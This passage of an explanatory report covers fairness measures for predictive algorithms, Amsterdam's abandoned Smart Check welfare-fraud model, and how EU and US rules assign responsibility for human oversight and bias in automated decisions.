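| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

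An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. Retraining cannot change this while the precision, false negative rates and base rates stay the same, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

Chouldechova developed the argument to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The manufacturer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both races. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping precision equal, the score would have had to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

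### Choosing a measure

The developer has to decide which difference between groups matters most. This is usually the difference in the rate of the most harmful error, such as false positives for a fraud model or false negatives for a tool that selects patients for extra care.

Equal precision helps a person reviewing the output, because a flag deserves the same weight in every group. Suppose the fraud model instead has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups. Its precision is then 0.70 in the group with the higher base rate and 0.50 in the other. A reviewer who treats all flags alike will trust those in the second group too much. Chouldechova still thinks unequal precision may be the best compromise in some cases, partly because even a small difference in precision allows a much wider choice of error rates.

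### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government tried to do all this carefully with Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model, along with results the city calculated from its confidential data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with the people involved.

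Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model would send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts such as assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age.

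The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the size of that group. Officials reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table shows how much the choice mattered for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
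| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that city staff judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones worth investigating, so the measures could not all give the same result.

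The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. Among sound applications, they did the reverse. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

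But the correction also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, became even more disadvantaged. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

### What happened in the live pilot

When the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

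Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's bias with theirs. The earlier test is therefore the clearer evidence of how caseworkers treated different groups.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Staff had judged more than half of the applications in the training data worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model's cutoff was too low, which would explain why it flagged too many people but not why the people it flagged changed. The weights came from past investigations and may have overcorrected if new applicants differed from earlier ones.

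Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the women and 16.4 percent of the men, making the risk 22 percent higher for women. The 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about −0.2 to 7.4 percentage points. A longer pilot would have given a clearer answer, and the project's staff wanted another 12 months.

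In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed such bias. The team could not say with confidence that the model did not discriminate, and continuing would have exposed more people to investigation. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

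Amsterdam had good reason to stop, since the model had failed at its main task as well as on fairness. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to them was also a choice. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

The city's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project from the beginning. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. That objection would still have applied if wrongful investigations had been distributed perfectly evenly.

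### Whether corrections last in clinical models

Amsterdam discovered the problem because it tested the corrected model on new applicants. Medical researchers have often stopped before that stage. In *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 studies. Nine had validated their models only internally, and one examined a model in routine use. In eight of the studies, researchers tried to reduce racial bias, and all eight attempts succeeded by the measure the researchers had chosen.

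One of the larger improvements was in a model for predicting postpartum depression, where reweighting raised the selection rate ratio from 0.31 to 0.79 and nearly eliminated a 19-point gap in the share of true cases found. Reweighting also worked better than removing race from the model. Two studies that tried to reduce bias during training, using different methods from Agarwal and colleagues', had little success. Huang and colleagues warn that a model that appears unbiased in one setting may be biased in another.

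More recent research still gives hospitals little guidance. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025) examined 35 Dutch public health studies published from 2021 to 2025 and found pervasive gaps in how researchers identified, discussed and reported algorithmic bias. A hospital that adopts a model with a fairness constraint would be wise to treat the developer's figures as a starting point and measure the disparity again on its own patients.

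A small change can break a fairness constraint. Suppose a hospital sets its thresholds so that the model misses 20 percent of true cases in each group, and scores among true cases have a standard deviation of 10 points. A second hospital uses the same model and thresholds but a different scanner, which lowers group B's scores by 4 points. The average score among group B's true cases is 8.4 points above the threshold at the first hospital but only 4.4 points above it at the second. The model therefore misses Φ(−0.44), or about 33 percent, of group B's true cases at the second hospital.

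### Losing accuracy and levelling down

A fairness constraint can make a model less accurate because it rules out some models that would make fewer errors overall. The size of the loss depends on the fairness measure. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much profit a lender would keep under different rules, compared with choosing the most profitable cutoff for each racial group.

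| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

These losses are specific to the example, in which a default on any account counted against the borrower, but they show that a lender can remove one important gap at a fairly small loss and lose much more by removing others. In the hiring example, the lower cutoff for group B even reduced total errors, because the tool had been underrating that group.

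A more serious objection is that a developer can achieve equality by making one group worse off. After the employer lowers group B's cutoff to 56, the false negative rate is 20 percent in both groups, but the false positive rate is 36 percent in group B and 20 percent in group A. To equalise the false positive rates without improving the model, the employer could take the applicants from group A, randomly reject about 5 percent of those the tool recommended, and randomly invite about 21 percent of those it did not. Both error rates would then match, but the employer would interview 16 more unsuited people from group A, and nobody in group B would benefit.

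Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that under equalised odds, a model can perform only as well as it does for the group it predicts worst. In their lending example, this made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of every race to get a loan. They argue that this loss of accuracy gives the lender a reason to collect better information about the groups it predicts badly. That may work for a bank that can afford the research, but a small employer using a vendor's tool may have no way to improve it. Such an employer could equalise only the more harmful type of error, or allow a modest gap in the other.

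### Using data about people's groups

Setting a different score threshold for each group requires the software to know each person's group when it makes a recommendation. It also means that people with identical scores can get different recommendations, which may be unlawful. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) defines direct discrimination as treating someone differently from another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, without an objective justification. An employer might argue that a 57 in group B is comparable to a 61 in group A because the tool underrates group B, but it would need good evidence of that underrating.

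Reweighting and constrained training avoid part of this problem because the developer needs group data only during training, and the finished model can apply one rule to everyone.

Many institutions do not have reliable group data. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that Hardt and colleagues' method assumes the developer knows each person's true group. If an employer guesses ethnicity from names, some people will get the wrong cutoff. Without any group data, a developer can't check whether a constraint holds. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a way to search for bias without demographic data and tests it on an algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency used until 2023. The search can show an auditor where to look, but someone still has to find out who the affected people are.

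### Subgroups that nobody measured

A model can satisfy a fairness constraint for each characteristic separately and still treat people with some combinations of characteristics badly. Suppose a fraud model has these false positive rates, and the four subgroups contain equal numbers of innocent people.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| No migration background | 10% | 30% | 20% |
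| Both backgrounds | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The rates of wrongful flags are equal by sex and by background, but migrant women are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as migrant men. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, raised this objection before the pilot. He added that even if the city fixed the problem for migrant women, the model might still be unfair to people in certain postcodes.

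Developers can add fairness constraints for combinations of characteristics, but there is soon too little data for each combination. Five characteristics with two values each produce 32 subgroups. Amsterdam's 1,600 pilot applications would average 50 per subgroup, enough to detect only very large gaps. Developers therefore have to decide which subgroups are most likely to be harmed, and affected people may be able to help with that.

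### Outcome labels that are already biased

Every constraint on error rates depends on the records used to define an error. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 welfare applications, and that 100 from each group deserve investigation. Past caseworkers labelled group A's applications correctly, but they also wrongly labelled 50 sound applications from group B as deserving investigation. In both groups, a model flags 80 percent of the applications labelled as deserving investigation and 10 percent of the rest.

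The error rates are identical only when measured against the labels. The model flags 90 of group A's 900 sound applications, or 10 percent. In group B it flags 40 of the 50 mislabelled applications and 85 of the other 850, which makes 125 out of 900, or 13.9 percent. The constraint cannot correct this, because those 40 mistakes appear in the records as correct flags.

The outcome data used to build and test a model can be unreliable. Amsterdam admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgment. Chouldechova notes that data on reoffending cover only the people the police catch, and the FBI figures she cites show that American police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, a score can look fair in the data when it isn't. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a reliable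 outcome before applying their method. Sometimes developers must change what the model predicts, as with the care-management score.

### Overrides of a constrained model

A fairness constraint applies to the model's output, but a reviewer can still depart from that output. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, describes how an employee would recheck every flagged application before a full investigation. Other staff could also send unflagged applications to investigators. So even if the model had wrongly flagged each group at the same rate, the groups might still have been wrongly investigated at different rates.

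In the hiring example, the lower cutoff for group B means that the tool recommends 80 percent of suited applicants in each group. Suppose managers reject 10 percent of the suited applicants it recommends from group A and 30 percent of those from group B, and invite nobody else. The final false negative rates are:

Group A: 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 28 percent

Group B: 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 = 44 percent

The managers have reopened a gap of 16 points. Some might do this out of prejudice, which persisted among the German professionals who used a "fair" AI. Others might distrust the lower cutoff when they see a recommendation next to a score of 57. Managers may also notice that recommended applicants from group B prove unsuited somewhat more often (18 of 58, compared with 20 of 100 in group A) and become stricter with all recommended applicants from that group.

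The employer would have to change how managers use their discretion, because adjusting the tool again would not solve this. If managers kept rejecting 30 percent of group B's suited candidates, the tool would have to recommend 0.72 / 0.70, or 103 percent, of those candidates to bring the group's final rate down to 28 percent.

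## What the law asks of reviewers and institutions

Anti-discrimination law applies to an institution's final decisions, so an employer with a fair tool can still be liable if its managers' decisions reintroduce a disparity between groups. Laws on automated tools differ in whom they rely on to prevent discrimination. EU law requires that a person be able to reject individual outputs, and it also places duties on the companies that build and use the tool. The main US rule on clinical tools instead requires hospitals and insurers to look for tools that use traits such as race, and to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination.

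### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

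An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a reviewer can take a decision outside it. Guidance from European data protection authorities limits this by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. A manager who approves every score without opening the file would not count. If the manager reads only the applications that the tool recommends, the employer has arguably rejected everyone else automatically.

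In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used its scores to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The ruling would probably not cover a tool used like the AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, because the professionals relied on it so little, although its preferences still affected some of their choices.

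Article 22 mainly helps someone who knows that a decision about them was wrong. An applicant who lost six points because of their accent has no way to know that. Under the preamble, organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects, but a preamble is not binding by itself.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The law firm White & Case reported in summer 2026, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that the EU was still negotiating its proposed GDPR amendments.

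### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
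- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

The hiring manager reviewing the score of 54 could have all these abilities and still not know that the score was too low. The Act also has rules that could catch such a fault across many applicants, and they divide the work between the provider and the *deployer*, the institution that uses the system.

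| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds in oversight measures or specifies ones for the deployer | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Data | Examines training data for biases likely to cause discrimination, and takes steps to reduce them | Ensures that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Performance | Documents accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends people to use the system | Monitors the system and suspends its use if it may present a serious risk |
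| Records | Makes the system keep logs automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

A provider that tested its transcription software on speakers with different accents could find the fault before selling the tool. But the Act sets no threshold for when a disparity is too large. Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, it also doesn't require employers to publish selection rates by group.

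### Automation bias and who must prevent it

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. During drafting, the European Parliament warned that a person in the loop could not always correct the system. It cited experiments and called for training and safer design. The final preamble omits this explanation.

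Article 14 gives the provider the duty to enable awareness of automation bias. This is awkward because the deployer controls many of the causes of that bias. A provider can change the screen and the instructions, but it cannot give the hiring manager more than five minutes per applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers suitable training and support. That reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

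Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply with Article 14 just by adding a warning to the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The experiments on warnings support this view. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider worried about automation bias could design its tool so that people override it too often. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people it decides about.

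The duty is also hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have reached the same conclusion without the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked. Time stamps could also help. If they showed that a manager approved 40 recommendations in ten minutes, they could establish that the manager was not paying attention, but showing that the tool was biased against a group would require a separate comparison of results.

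### The delay until 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the new compliance dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. A hiring tool falls under the first date, and an AI component of a medical device would generally fall under the second. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities have a later deadline instead.

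The amendment may make auditing easier. Many audits need ethnicity data, and the GDPR restricts its use, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for some data processing to detect bias. Article 22 and existing anti-discrimination law still apply to these tools.

### The US rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal funding. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the regulation, defines these as automated or non-automated tools that support clinical decision-making, which includes printed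 formulas as well as AI models.

The provision, 45 CFR 92.210, has three parts:

1. A covered institution must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
2. It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use.

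The general prohibition took effect on 5 July 2024. Institutions had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the other two parts.

The rule does not ban race as an input. A hospital that found a race coefficient in its kidney equation could replace the equation, or try to justify keeping it and reduce the risk in another way. When HHS published the rule, it said that what counts as "reasonable efforts" would depend partly on the institution's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital system that customised a model would therefore be expected to do more than a small clinic using a standard calculator.

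### Why the duty falls on the institution

Section 1557 applies to whoever receives federal money. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* lists hospitals, health care providers and insurers as examples. A doctor who runs a practice can also be covered, but a nurse employed by a hospital does not take on the hospital's duty by reading a score.

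Making hospitals responsible also makes practical sense because a hospital can change the equation behind every kidney estimate its laboratory reports, rather than relying on doctors to disregard individual estimates. Some tools don't let users override an output, and section 92.210 makes no exception for those tools. If a hospital's software automatically excludes low-scoring patients from a program, the hospital cannot meet its duty by telling doctors to use their judgment.

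The same regulation does require human review of individual outputs in machine translation. When a hospital uses it for a text that is critical to a patient's rights or where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must check the translation. The translator can find mistakes by comparing the translation with the original, whereas a doctor who receives a risk score usually has nothing equivalent to compare it with.

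The duty to identify tools depends on whether their inputs measure a protected trait. The care-management score that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it. The hospital's duty to reduce the risk of discrimination also seems to cover race, since the third part of the rule is not limited to the trait that made the hospital identify the tool. If a model left out age and sex, it could have the same racial bias and neither duty would apply. A pulse oximeter reading does not measure a protected trait either. The general prohibition still applies in both cases, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for bias.

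The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many tools used in health care do not meet the definition, so the provision does not cover them. Software that only schedules appointments, for instance, may disadvantage a group even though it supports no clinical decision.

If HHS finds discrimination, it can require remedies for former patients and for people who would have taken part in a program without the discrimination. If a tool controls access to care, HHS could therefore order the hospital to find patients whom the tool wrongly kept out.

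### Whether the US rule is in force in late 2026

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, lists the affected provisions in a June 2026 notice. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the rest of the regulation remains in force, according to the notice. Section 92.210 was still in the online code in mid-July.

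A week later, HHS weakened a related protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS had also used it against *disparate impact*, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. HHS ended this in July 2026, with immediate effect, arguing that liability for unequal effects had pushed institutions towards racial balancing. It will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when assessing whether discrimination was intentional.

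LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, points out that the change is limited to Title VI, so section 92.210 formally remains in effect. But section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may well interpret the two alike. Suppose a hospital's model leaves out race but systematically underestimates how ill Black patients are. An audit could establish the disparity, but knowing about it is not usually enough to prove that the hospital intended it.

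Patients have little chance of enforcing the old standard themselves. LeadingAge notes that a 2001 Supreme Court ruling barred individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI and left enforcement to the agencies that have now abandoned it.

The change could also deter some corrections. LeadingAge reports that HHS removed a provision that allowed institutions to give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients might now worry more about being accused of intentional discrimination. Finding a better measure of illness and applying one threshold to everyone would be safer.

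HHS still enforces section 1557. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that admissions at Duke University's medical school had violated both that section and Title VI. Because the case concerned admissions, it is weak evidence of how strictly the department will police clinical tools. In late 2026, hospitals still have a legal duty to look for tools that use protected traits, but the consequences of failing to do so are much less clear.

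### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

In a paper on human oversight, Green examined 41 policies covering government algorithms. Some forbade decisions made solely by an algorithm, some required that staff be free to depart from its output, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. All 41 rested on the assumption that people could oversee algorithms well, but Green concluded from the research that people mostly could not.

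Green argues that such policies can then cause harm themselves. An agency can defend a controversial tool it wants by citing the reviewer as a safeguard, even if nobody has shown that the reviewer can catch the tool's errors. If the tool later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required that judges receive a written warning that, among other things, some studies had questioned whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The judge is then responsible for dealing with the problem but cannot tell from the warning whether a particular defendant's score is too high.

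Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate to use one for the decision at all, and that evidence supports its planned form of oversight. It would then publish this justification for democratic review and could proceed only with approval.

This standard could be very hard to meet. The Colorado child protection trial comes close to the kind of evidence Green wants, but even that trial included too few Black children to support strong conclusions about race. A small agency might never have enough cases to prove that its oversight works for every group.

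Green's test might also hold new tools to a standard that existing practice could not meet. Amsterdam, for example, dropped its welfare model in favour of caseworkers who were also biased. The test would be fairer if agencies compared the tool and its reviewers with the current process and published the results for both. It would still stop an agency from presenting an untested reviewer as its main protection against bias.

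### What human review can still protect

The best reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides correcting bias. Crootof and colleagues include protecting people's dignity and making someone accountable for the decision. Audits provide neither, and both can matter to a person refused a benefit even if the refusal stands.

Appeals can also correct individual decisions. An applicant who learns that the software garbled an answer can ask the employer to listen to the recording. The GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision are well suited to this kind of mistake because the applicant can describe it and a reviewer can check it.

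But appeals may help some groups more than others. In the invented hiring example, suppose half of the wrongly rejected applicants from group A appeal, but only a fifth of those from group B, perhaps because they are less confident in English. If every appeal succeeds, 10 people from group A and 5 from group B get an interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate before appeals | 20% | 50% |
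| Wrongly rejected applicants who appeal | 10 of 20 | 5 of 25 |
| False negative rate after appeals | 10% | 40% |

All 15 people are better off, and the employer was right to hear them. But the gap in rejection rates is still 30 percentage points, and a suitable applicant from group B is now four times as likely to be rejected as one from group A, up from two and a half times.

Green's argument and this reply are compatible if the law keeps the purposes separate. The law can fairly hold a reviewer responsible for listening to the applicant, reading the file and giving honest reasons. It should hold the institution responsible for how the tool treats each group, because the institution chose the tool and has everyone's results.
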